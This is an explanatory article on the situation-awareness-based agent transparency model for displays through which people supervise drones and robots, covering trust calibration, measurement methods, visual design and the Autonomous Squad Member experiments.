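# Situation-awareness-based agent transparency in the supervision of autonomous systems

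## The supervisor's task and how experiments measure it

Situation-awareness-based agent transparency is an approach to designing the displays through which people oversee drones, ground robots and other autonomous systems. Chen, Procci and colleagues set it out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. In this literature, an agent is software or a robot that perceives, plans and acts towards goals with some independence. Its transparency is how well the interface lets an operator understand its intent, reasoning, performance and expected outcomes. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts what an agent should report into three levels: what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will follow.

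In a hypothetical case, an operator at a coastal base supervises two drones, a ground robot and an uncrewed patrol boat. Radar detects a small unidentified boat heading for the fuel pier. A planning agent compares the four vehicles and proposes sending the northern drone for a closer look, arriving in four minutes. The operator has perhaps half a minute to accept the plan or override it and send another vehicle. The other vehicles have their own tasks, and the plan may rest on a mistake, such as an hour-old wind reading.

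### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) distinguishes supervisory control from manual control by who closes the control loop. A person steering a boat by hand watches its course and continually corrects the rudder. Under supervisory control, a computer tracks and corrects the course through its own sensors and motors, while the person sets the initial conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments. This removes most of the manual work, but the system still depends on human decisions and is therefore still subject to human error.

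Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. At the coastal base, the agent has taken over much of the planning, leaving the operator to judge a plan they did not make, which is a different skill from making one.

Delivery companies already have one pilot supervise several drones. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a remote pilot at the drone company Flytrex who watches up to ten delivery drones at once over Dallas. The pilot follows each delivery from an operations centre instead of flying the drones, and steps in when something goes wrong. In one case, the wind picked up seconds after take-off and the pilot brought the drone back. In the United States, this arrangement still needs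 special permission, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* for the delivery company Wing. With larger aircraft, each person supervises fewer at once and the work is more tentative. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports a simulation in which one person on the ground supervised three.

### Situation awareness and how operators lose it

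To judge the agent's plan, the operator needs to know what is going on. The SAT model draws on the psychologist Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which divides this knowledge into three levels. At the first level, a person perceives the relevant facts, such as that the northern drone's battery is at 35 per cent and the wind has risen. At the second level, the person understands what the facts mean together, which here is that the drone will fly out against the wind and use most of its charge. The third level is projection, where the person predicts that the drone will have to turn back before it gets a proper look at the boat.

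Each level depends on the one below it, and an operator can fail at any of them. One operator may never notice the battery reading. Another may notice both the battery and the wind but fail to connect them, and so see nothing wrong with the plan even though the screen showed everything needed to reject it.

Supervising several vehicles makes such failures more likely. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, points to vehicles with differing capabilities and to frequent replanning as conditions change, both of which add to the operator's workload and compete for attention. Operators are then likely to lose awareness, rely too much on the automation, and see their own skills decline. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes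 a US Air Force general, Luke Cropsey, who was discussing pilots who will direct drones from their own aircraft, on a cognitive load that is "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators in real time".

Supervisors can have too much work, but they can also become complacent, which means they check an agent too little because they expect it to be right. An agent that performs well gives them little reason to look closely. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much of the later research builds on, gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

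Researchers use the term misuse for relying on automation when it is wrong. It may be an error of omission, where the operator misses a problem because no alert came, or an error of commission, where the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. Disuse is rejecting automation that is right. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. If the agent at the coastal base has mistakenly flagged five fishing boats as intruders in one morning, the operator may well dismiss a sixth warning that is correct.

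An agent that gives no reasons can lead people to trust it too little or too much. Bhaskara notes that operators often struggle to understand why an autonomous agent made a particular decision, and that they then question its accuracy and trust it less. But an operator who cannot see the agent's reasons also cannot spot a bad one, and under time pressure may accept the decision anyway.

### Calibrated trust

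Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that often, but not always, accompanies trust. An operator may trust the agent but do the job by hand because setting up the automation takes too long, or distrust it but accept its plan because there is no time to make another.

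The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Trust that exceeds the agent's capabilities (overtrust) tends to produce misuse, while trust that falls short of them (distrust) tends to produce disuse. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Trust has good resolution when differences in capability produce comparable differences in trust. An operator who trusts an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Trust has high specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments. The operator at the base might trust the agent's route planning but not its identification of boats, and might trust either one less once fog comes in.

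What should such trust rest on? Lee and See sort the evidence into three kinds:

- *Purpose* is why designers built the automation, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A planner built for choosing patrol routes may be a poor guide to an emergency.
- *Process* is how the automation works, and whether its method suits the task. An operator who knows that the planner ranks drones by distance alone will expect trouble on a windy day.
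- *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done before: its reliability, its predictability, what it can and cannot manage.

Performance is easier to observe than purpose or process, since an operator sees results every day. But trust based on performance alone can be fragile, and Lee and See suggest that understanding the agent's purpose makes trust steadier. A record of past successes is also a poor guide to conditions it doesn't cover, so in those conditions the operator has to reason from what the agent is for and how it works.

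### The possible outcomes

Chen and colleagues combine these ideas in a table that crosses the quality of the agent's advice with the operator's response. The terms in the last column come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell a signal from noise. Here, the signal is correct advice.

| Agent's advice | Operator's decision | Use of the agent | Trust | Signal-detection term |
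|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts it | Proper use | Calibrated | Hit |
| Correct | Overrides it with something worse | Disuse | Distrust | Miss |
| Wrong | Overrides it with the right correction | Proper disuse | Calibrated | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Misuse | Overtrust | False alarm |
| Wrong | Overrides it with another mistake | Error | Error | Error |

As the bottom row shows, an operator may see that the northern drone is a bad choice but then send the ground robot, which cannot reach the pier. This cannot happen in an experiment that offers only two plans, one of them right, so its results may overstate the ability of people who can recognise a fault but could not repair it.

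The trust column also needs some caution, because it infers an attitude from a single decision. Someone who accepts every plan without reading it will score a hit each time the agent is right, and each hit will appear in the table as calibrated trust. Only the same person's responses to wrong advice can reveal the habit.

A transparent display should raise both hits and correct rejections. It need not raise trust, and Chen and colleagues explicitly do not expect it to. A clear view of the agent should raise trust if the agent is reliable and lower it if the agent is unreliable. For example, if the display reveals that the agent has been using an hour-old wind reading, the operator should trust the agent less, at least until the reading is updated. Higher trust in an experiment therefore can't be counted as a benefit without knowing how reliable the agent was.

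### What the measures can show

Most of the experiments use simulators, partly for safety and partly so that the experimenter knows which advice is correct. However, Sheridan and Hennessy warned in 1984 that small laboratory tasks may leave out conditions that are critical in real operations, and they considered experienced participants essential.

**Hits and correct rejections** are the most direct measures of whether people use an agent well, and a study needs to report both. Suppose the agent is right in eight cases out of ten. An operator who accepts everything makes eight right decisions, with a hit rate of 100 per cent and no correct rejections. An operator who accepts seven of the eight good plans and rejects one of the two bad ones also makes eight right decisions, but only this second operator is exercising any judgement. Signal detection theory offers separate scores for how well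 people tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to accept advice in general. The counts do not show why people decided as they did. They also require the agent to be wrong fairly often, since an agent that errs once in a hundred plans might make no errors in an hour's session. People may be more watchful with an agent that errs so often than with one that rarely does.

Experimenters usually measure decision time as the seconds from the agent's proposal to the operator's response. This matters when delay can cause harm, as when a boat is approaching a pier. Decision time is ambiguous on its own, because a quick response may come from a clear display or from an operator who has stopped checking, and a slow one from careful thought or from confusion. It becomes informative when experimenters also measure accuracy, because they can then see whether a richer display improves decisions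 without slowing them.

The **NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)** is a workload questionnaire. After a task, participants rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the six ratings into a score. Transparency studies use it because more information gives the operator more to read. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise for that reason, though they thought the agent could offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the operator, such as the chances of success. The ratings measure how hard the work felt, usually over a whole session, so they can miss thirty seconds of overload in an otherwise easy half-hour. A low score also does not show whether the operator was comfortable or inattentive.

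In the **Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)**, which Endsley also developed, the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the northern drone is, whether it has enough charge to return and what the boat will do next. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so SAGAT tests what people know rather than how aware they feel. However, it interrupts the task and relies on memory, and operators have little reason to memorise a battery reading they can look up in a second. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, so well-informed people may still decide badly. For a long time transparency researchers seldom measured awareness, and only one of the five experiments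 that Bhaskara reviewed in 2017 did so.

**Trust questionnaires.** Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I can depend on the system". Some questionnaires treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes, while others ask about purpose, process and performance. Scores on the two kinds can be only weakly related, so a rise in "trust" may not mean the same thing in two studies. Attitudes also do not reliably predict behaviour. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire about people's tendency to be complacent. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants who had scored as more complacent detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for those with low scores. A single trust rating also cannot show whether trust is calibrated to the agent's reliability. To test that, an experimenter has to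 vary the agent's reliability across conditions and see whether trust changes with it.

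## The three levels of the SAT model

To catch a bad plan, an operator needs the right information on the screen, and the SAT model is a proposal about what that information is. Chen and colleagues sort it into three levels:

- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current goal, the actions it proposes, its progress and its present state, such as a vehicle's fuel and position.
- Level 2 covers why. It includes the agent's reasoning, the trade-offs between alternatives, and the constraints and affordances the agent took into account. (An affordance is something that helps, such as a clear line of sight.)
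- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen: the predicted consequences, the chance of success or failure, and how uncertain those predictions are.

### What the model borrowed

The SAT model takes its three-part structure from Endsley's levels of perception, understanding and projection, but applies it to what an agent should show about its own part in a situation rather than to what a person knows about the whole situation.

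The model took the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework from computer science, where Rao and Georgeff set it out in 1995 to describe rational agents. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes beliefs as what the agent knows, desires as what it wants to bring about, and intentions as the desires it is currently acting upon. In the cycle Bhaskara describes, the agent updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and its own inferences, selects a goal, and then carries out a plan. A BDI agent therefore already stores much of what an operator would want to know. Its goals and intentions belong to level 1, but its beliefs don't all belong to one level. In Chen and colleagues' example of a planner for several uncrewed vehicles, weather reports belong to level 1, and environmental constraints on the plan belong to level 2.

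The third source is Lee and See's account of trust, which identifies purpose, process and performance as three kinds of evidence. Lee proposed in 2012 that a display should show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator. Chen and colleagues place them in level 1, but narrow purpose from what designers built the automation for to the agent's current goal. For example, a display that reads "find the missing dinghy" doesn't show whether the planner was designed for searches in fog.

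### A harbour search in fog

Suppose that a dinghy with one person aboard has gone missing in a harbour, and fog has come down. The operator has several drones, and a planning agent proposes sending two of them. A level 1 report might read:

> Goal: find the missing dinghy. Plan: Drone A searches the east basin and Drone C searches the west basin, leaving now. Both are ready. Battery: A 90 per cent, C 70 per cent.

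The operator can check that the agent has the right goal and that both drones are free. They may also notice that Drone B, which is nearest to the harbour, stays on the ground, and that neither route crosses the ferry channel between the basins. Either could be a mistake or a sensible choice, and nothing on the screen helps the operator tell which, so swapping in Drone B would be a guess.

At levels 1+2, the agent adds its reasons:

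> Visibility is 200 metres. A and C have thermal cameras, which can pick out a person in this fog. B is nearer but has only an ordinary camera. Drones may not fly over the ferry channel while ferries are running.

The operator can now see that the agent was right to leave Drone B behind but wrong to avoid the channel. The harbour office had stopped the ferries when the fog came down, and nobody told the agent. The operator can have the agent drop the constraint on the channel and plan again. Doing so requires a control as well as a display, so Chen and colleagues include "directability", the operator's ability to change the agent's assumptions and guide its problem-solving, among the features that an interface needs.

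For the new plan, levels 1+2+3 add a prediction:

> The drones will cover the whole harbour in 18 minutes, with an 80 per cent chance of finding the dinghy. Drone C will land with 20 per cent charge and miss its next patrol.

Until now, the operator could judge whether the plan made sense but not whether it was good enough. The tide turns in ten minutes and could carry the dinghy out to sea, so 18 minutes is too long. The operator can launch the drones and send a patrol boat to wait at the harbour mouth. They can also decide whether the search is worth a missed patrol, and find cover for that patrol.

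With uncertainty, the report gains three more sentences:

> The visibility reading is 40 minutes old. The plan assumes that visibility is still 200 metres. At 100 metres, the search would take about 36 minutes.

At half the visibility, each pass covers a strip half as wide, so the drones need twice as many passes, and neither has enough charge for that. The operator can now ask the harbour office for a fresh reading, or launch at once and get a third drone with a thermal camera ready to take over. Without those sentences, the operator would have had no reason to do either, because the 18-minute figure seemed certain.

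### Where uncertainty belongs

In the 2014 model, uncertainty is part of level 3. When Chen's group restated the model in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), they explained that this is because predictions depend on many factors whose outcomes nobody knows precisely. But level 1 information can also be uncertain, as with the doubtful reading of present conditions in the harbour. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a model by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty arises at several levels of situation awareness, beginning with doubts about the data.

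Later experimenters therefore treated uncertainty as a separate addition, labelled "U". In one experiment with a simulated supply-carrying robot, the fullest display was "1+2+3+U", where U covered the robot's uncertainty about the information on the screen, including the location of a hazard. Separating uncertainty also lets experimenters test whether showing it helps people who already have the predictions.

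Not every study made the split in the same way. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which the most detailed display added uncertainty to the agent's reasons, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", but had no separate layer of predicted outcomes. Stowers and colleagues included both predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Their uncertainty statements gave the uncertain factor and the assumption the agent had made to continue planning. The harbour report follows that pattern, which is useful because an operator can check an assumption more easily than a general warning.

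Uncertainty is itself hard to express. Chen and colleagues point out that people misread extreme probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. People also take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, so "a 20 per cent chance of missing the dinghy" may lead to a different decision from "an 80 per cent chance of finding it". They suggest ranges and graphics in place of bare numbers, and for military use they prefer stating the chance of success to stating the chance of failure. They admit that the research is "anything but clear". In one study of bets on basketball games, people made worse choices when given numerical probabilities than when given verbal cues.

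### Kinds of information, not steps

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues say that the SAT levels need not, because they are "simply different aspects" of transparency. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). In the harbour example, these are two drones and 18 minutes, which take a few seconds to read. But the operator would probably miss the mistake about the ferries. Leaving out the reasons is safest when the operator is unlikely to know anything relevant that the agent doesn't.

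The levels are not wholly independent, although the 2018 paper describes them that way. An operator cannot interpret "18 minutes" without knowing which plan it refers to. One kind of information can also support more than one level of awareness. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) treats transparency levels as distinct from situation awareness but designed to support it. It notes that people who know a task well can infer an agent's intent from minimal cues. An experienced drone pilot who sees the battery readings and the fog may not need a prediction to know that the search will leave little margin.

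Although the model allows any combination, nearly all the experiments add the levels cumulatively. A typical series has four displays: 1, 1+2, 1+2+3 and 1+2+3+U. At each step, people get both a new kind of information and more information in total. If they decide better with 1+2+3 than with 1+2, the predictions may have helped, or any further relevant detail might have helped as much. If they decide worse, the predictions may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read.

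A cumulative series also leaves out the level 1+3 display that Chen and colleagues recommend for a hurried operator. If experimenters always show level 1 and include or omit reasons, predictions and uncertainty independently, there are eight possible displays, of which the usual series tests four. This shortcut is understandable because testing all eight would take more participants or longer sessions, but it means experimenters cannot tell whether predictions work as well without reasons.

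### Lyons's alternative

A year before the SAT report, *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) sorted the information by subject. Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, described four "models" of what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings, and two of what it should convey about the human. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) treats SAT, which is built on levels, and Lyons's scheme, which is built on dimensions, as the main approaches in the field. The table applies Lyons's models to the harbour, though their match with the SAT levels is approximate.

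| Lyons's model | What it covers | Harbour example | Nearest SAT level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the robot exists and how it behaves towards people | A drone turns back at 15 per cent charge, even against an order | Level 1, in part |
| Task | Goals, progress, capabilities and errors | Drone A has searched half the east basin | Mostly level 1 |
| Analytical | How the robot reaches decisions | The planner compares cameras before distances | Level 2 |
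| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | Visibility is 200 metres | Level 1, or level 2 if it limits the plan |
| Teamwork | Who does what, and how much autonomy the robot has | The agent plans routes and the operator approves launches | None |
| Human state | The person's workload, emotions and fatigue | The operator has six unread alerts | None |

Lyons's examples come from search and rescue. The example for the task model is a robot that hovers over one spot. It looks broken if its supervisor thinks it is returning to base, but not if the supervisor knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life. The example for the analytical model is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. A supervisor who knows this, and who hears that someone has compromised the ground sensors, can take more control of the robot's navigation.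 As with the mistake about the ferries, the person has information that the machine lacks and needs to see where it matters.

Sorting by subject does not imply that one kind of information is higher than another, but Lyons has no separate category for predictions, which showed the harbour operator that the plan was too slow. The original SAT model includes predictions but, unlike Lyons's, does not cover what the agent should know about the operator, only what the operator should know about the agent. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) criticises this omission. It is a little surprising, because Chen and colleagues cite a paper by Lyons and Havig, who argue that people and machines need shared awareness and shared intent. A later, dynamic version of the SAT model covers both directions.

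### Does transparency belong to the display or the operator?

Lyons also suggests that people could learn much of the intentional and analytical models in training, before they see the display. Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a quality of the interface. Bhaskara, reviewing the same model, defines it as the operator's awareness of what the agent does, decides and intends. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, return to the interface and say that the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects should be directly observable there.

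How transparency is defined affects what an experiment can show. If it means the operator's awareness, then "transparency improves awareness" is true by definition. The claim becomes testable if transparency means what the display discloses, but then a screen that nobody understands could still count as transparent. Chen and colleagues' definition falls between the two, since it treats transparency as a quality of the interface that depends on whether the interface helps people comprehend the agent. Taken strictly, their definition would stop designers from calling a display transparent until they had tried it on operators. In practice, experimenters call a display more transparent when it shows more. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, explicitly adopts that usage and defines transparency as disclosing complexity that the automation would otherwise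 hide.

In fields such as remote control and computer networking, "transparent" has the opposite meaning. It describes technology that people don't notice because they seem to deal directly with the task. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing-through" transparency and the SAT kind "seeing-into" transparency. They illustrate the difference with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down without the pilots' knowledge and had been left out of the flight crew's manual by Boeing. When faulty sensors triggered the software on two flights, the pilots fought a system they could not see into, and both aircraft crashed. Yet electronic stability control in cars also works unseen, and it saves thousands of lives a year. An agent that asks a supervisor to approve its plans can hardly stay invisible,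 but that doesn't mean every part of it should be displayed.

Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models as guides to what a system should disclose, how and when. The SAT model is more specific about what to disclose than about how or when. Chen and colleagues survey many ways of displaying the information visually, but the three levels provide no basis for choosing among them. Chen and colleagues say little about timing beyond the remark about the hurried operator.

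### How firmly the levels fix their content

The boundaries between the levels are loose even on what to disclose. Chen and colleagues list past performance under both level 2 and level 3. They put the agent's "planning process" in level 1 and its "reasoning process" in level 2, and a designer could easily take these for the same thing. In the experiment with the supply-carrying robot, the level 1 display already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. The next display added the top "motivator" behind its actions, although both look like reasons.

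Skraaning and colleagues found such inconsistencies between displays from the laboratory that created the model, and within single displays, where the same content appeared at more than one level. They regard the model as the most ambitious account of seeing-into transparency, but they fault its "weak conceptual foundations" and its ambiguous content and structure. Their argument rests on the difference between verification, which is checking that a display contains what the model prescribes, and validation, which is checking that such displays have the effects the model predicts. If two laboratories display different things and call both "level 3", a good result in one is weak evidence for the model. Skraaning and colleagues also want experiments to include a baseline condition, since a cumulative series compares each display only with other transparent displays.

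Chen and her co-authors see the model mainly as a way to work out what information people and agents need to make decisions together. Their 2018 paper gives an example much like the ferry channel. An agent plans around three constraints, and the operator, who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one of them. Without the agent's explanation, the operator might never have realised that the plan could be better. They also note that the model has been used with three quite different agents: the supply robot, an adviser on convoy routes and a planner for defending a base. These agents have different information to report, so some variation within each level is unavoidable.

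That is a good defence of the model as a designer's checklist. A designer who had worked through it would have noticed that the first harbour report gave no reasons and no forecast. It is a weaker defence of the model as a theory, because level 3 must be clearly defined before anyone can test its effects. Chen and colleagues made a more modest claim in 2014 and called for experiments comparing transparent displays in several domains, partly to find out whether the results would depend on the context.

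## Showing one robot's state, reasons and predictions on a screen

The SAT model doesn't specify how to present the information to an operator. The harbour planner's full report is more than a hundred words long, and reading it takes time when a dinghy is drifting towards the sea. Designers who use the model therefore show much of each level as lines, icons and colours on a map.

### From text to shapes

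Level 1 information is the easiest to draw because much of it concerns places. Chen and colleagues describe FLEX-IT, a prototype control interface for uncrewed vehicles, which shows a proposed route as a dashed line and makes the line solid once the operator confirms it, so the operator can tell a proposal from a plan under way without reading a label. Gauges can show the vehicle's state. For example, a speed dial with a red zone shows both the current speed and how close it is to the limit.

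Reasons are harder to show on a map, because while shading can mark a no-fly zone, a reason such as "Drone B has the wrong camera" has no location. Kilgore and Voshell, whose designs Chen and colleagues draw on, put such reasons into the vehicle icons. An icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and fainter the worse its equipment suits the task. On such a map of the harbour, Drone B would be large and faint, so the operator could see at once that it is close but unsuitable.

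Kilgore and Voshell also designed a fuel display. A grid of blocks represents the full tank, with a different colour for each planned task, grey for the reserve, and a bright red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. When the operator considers a new plan, its blocks appear in the grid, and they extend below the line if the plan needs too much fuel. The display thus shows the refuelling constraint (level 2) and the predicted fuel use (level 3) together.

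*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a display by Fuchs and colleagues that shows a drone's battery limits on a map. Dark shading covers the ground the drone has already searched, and light shading covers the ground it will search. Ground it lacks the charge to reach is unshaded. A yellow line marks the part of the route that the drone could reach but not return from, and a red line marks the part it could not reach.

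Designers show uncertainty by fading, blurring or enlarging parts of the display. Riveiro and colleagues' prototype for identifying threats in air traffic draws a red circle for an uncertain position and varies the thickness of a yellow line to show how uncertain the sensor data are. Operators who saw these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification.

These techniques do not use visual cues consistently. In Kilgore and Voshell's design, a faint icon means that a vehicle suits the task poorly, while in other displays faintness means that the agent is unsure. An operator who moved between the two could easily mistake "unsuitable" for "uncertain". Chen and colleagues suggest using icon size for arrival time in one place and for overall suitability in another.

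### Pictures and numbers

Many of these designs follow ecological interface design, an approach that Rasmussen and Vicente developed around 1990. It aims to draw the constraints of the work as shapes, so that operators can see a limit instead of calculating it. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) explains the approach through Rasmussen's three kinds of mental processing. In skill-based processing, people respond directly to what they see. In rule-based processing, they rely on a convention, such as red for danger. In knowledge-based processing, they have to work out what an ambiguous sign means.

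An operator who reads "Fuel: 37 per cent" has to reason slowly from knowledge, considering the distance, the reserve and the vehicle's other tasks. If the screen shows fuel as blocks, with a red line marking the low level, the operator needs only a glance and a simple rule. Cha and colleagues cite a study by Jamieson in which people using an ecological display for a petrochemical plant scored higher and diagnosed faults better than people using the existing display. In studies of agents that Chen and colleagues reviewed, ecological displays helped operators understand what an agent was doing and predict what it would do next.

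There is also some direct evidence that pictures can work better than numbers. Finger and Bisantz asked people to decide whether an icon represented a friendly object (a dove) or a hostile one (a skull and crossbones). Participants saw an icon degraded to reflect the uncertainty, the degraded icon with a probability beside it, or a clear icon with a probability. Those who saw the degraded icon alone did best.

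Graphic displays of uncertainty improved decisions in several of the experiments that Chen and colleagues reviewed, but not in all, and they did not reduce people's aversion to losses. Numbers may work better as frequencies, such as "8 in 10", than as probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that people reasoned better with frequencies, although Griffin and Buehler found that frequencies did not remove the usual errors.

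Bass and colleagues tested displays for automated air traffic control. Graphic marks showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability did, even when the display also explained the logic behind that probability. Adding the aircraft's projected path, which is level 3 information, did not significantly improve accuracy, so showing level 3 information may not always help.

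A picture can also hold so much information that the operator has to decode it from memory, which removes its advantage. De Visser and colleagues designed an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system. Chen and colleagues object that it has too many combinations to remember, and that two of them may differ in only one small detail.

Pictures seem best suited to comparisons and limits, such as which drone will arrive first or whether the fuel will last. A number may be more useful when the operator has to check a prediction against something the agent doesn't know about. The tide would turn in ten minutes, so the harbour operator needed to know that the search would take 18.

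### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM), the supply-carrying robot mentioned earlier, is a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. As it travels towards a rally point, it weighs competing motives, such as completing the mission and remaining able to do later tasks. It then chooses an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how much of its resources the action will use.

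Soldiers who may come under fire cannot study a complicated screen, so the display has an "at-a-glance" panel in one corner. One icon shows the robot's current plan, another the motive that counts most, and a third the predicted effect on its resources. One, two or three red blocks beside the third icon indicate a low, moderate or severe loss. If the robot plans to go round a fallen tree, for example, the panel might show a detour, a clock for saving time, and a battery with two red blocks. The wider display also shows the robot's estimate of what its human teammates are doing.

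A semi-opaque block shows a possible loss. One solid block and one semi-opaque block mean that the robot will certainly use a little of the resource and may use a moderate amount. On the map, a hazard whose exact location is unknown has a larger and fainter area around it.

Cha and colleagues point out that the panel doesn't show how heavily the robot weighs its different goals, which a supervisor may need to know. A soldier can see that saving time came first, but not whether it outweighed saving the battery narrowly or completely. The researchers suggest letting people call up this information when they want it.

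### A small first experiment

Boyce and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display on 45 students in three groups of 15. The students watched the robot follow a fixed path through six scenarios and answered questions at stops along the way.

All three groups saw green, yellow or red icons showing the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second group also saw red zones on the map for possible shelling, jamming or difficult ground, and green zones for friendly fire support, a clear signal or easy ground. The third group saw all of this, plus icons showing the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route and fainter zones where the robot was uncertain.

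| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Score on why resources fell | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | 30.8% | 38.1 |
| Status and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 | 85.5% | 37.2 |
| Status, reasons, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | 79.2% | 41.4 |

Trust rose only in the second group. The display accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in how trust changed (effect size η² = .137). But comparisons between pairs of groups found no reliable difference, and a second trust questionnaire showed no effect. The third group had also started with higher trust, so the second group's rise only brought it level with the third.

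The scores on why resources fell are less impressive than they look, because the first group's screen didn't contain the answer and the correct response for them was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left such questions out of the comparison between all three groups. On the four questions they kept, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A combined test found a difference among the groups, but follow-up tests did not show which groups differed. Workload did not differ reliably between the groups.

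Afterwards, Boyce and colleagues asked participants which parts of the display had been useful. In the second group, 11 of the 15 named the zones. In the third group, 12 named the current-status icons, three named the zones, and nobody named the predictions. When the screen showed more, people seem to have relied on its simplest part. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether predictions help, since the participants may hardly have looked at them. Boyce and colleagues thought the two sets of icons might have been too similar, and they described the study as better suited to be a pilot.

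In a conference paper, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015), the same four researchers concluded more confidently that transparency helped operators calibrate their trust without excess workload, though it did not support their awareness. The three-group experiment cannot support the claim about calibration because it did not compare a reliable robot with an unreliable one.

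### Four displays and better predictions

A second experiment used the redesigned panel and separated predictions from uncertainty. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) and *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) both describe this design. Cha and colleagues treat the two papers as accounts of one experiment.

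Sixty participants each used all four displays in the usual series, from 1 to 1+2+3+U. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one display. Because they compared each person's results across the displays, this experiment could detect smaller effects than the first. Participants monitored the robot while looking out for threats in a virtual environment. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused for SAGAT-style questions about its status, reasoning and predicted outcomes.

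Bhaskara sets out the results for each level of awareness:

- Knowledge of the robot's status did not differ between displays.
- Understanding of its reasoning was highest with 1+2+3, and reliably higher than with 1+2.
- Prediction of its future state was also highest with 1+2+3, and reliably higher than with either 1 or 1+2.

Trust followed the same pattern as prediction, while workload and perceived usability did not change. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the choice of display accounted for roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in awareness (effect sizes of .061 and .066) and 10 per cent of the variation in trust (.097). These are moderate effects, and much of the remaining variation presumably came from differences between people and situations.

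The improvement in prediction is easier to explain. The 1+2+3 display showed the robot's predicted resource use, and some questions were about predicted outcomes, so people could do better just by reading and remembering the icon. That is useful, since the first group of students appears to have ignored the predictions, but it doesn't show that people became better at working out for themselves what the robot would do.

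More surprisingly, adding the robot's top motive to the level 1 display did not reliably improve understanding, although it should have helped people understand the robot's reasoning. Understanding was higher when the display also included predictions, perhaps because a motive such as saving resources makes more sense beside the resources at stake. But even the 1+2+3 display was not reliably better than level 1 alone. The motive icon may have added little because the level 1 display already gave a reason of sorts.

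### Did uncertainty help?

Adding uncertainty information brought no measurable benefit. Awareness was no better than with 1+2+3, and trust was slightly but not significantly lower. Cha and colleagues suggest that uncertainty information undid the gains from the other levels, because the fullest display did not reliably outperform the two simplest ones. However, its scores fell between theirs and those of 1+2+3, and were not reliably worse than the latter.

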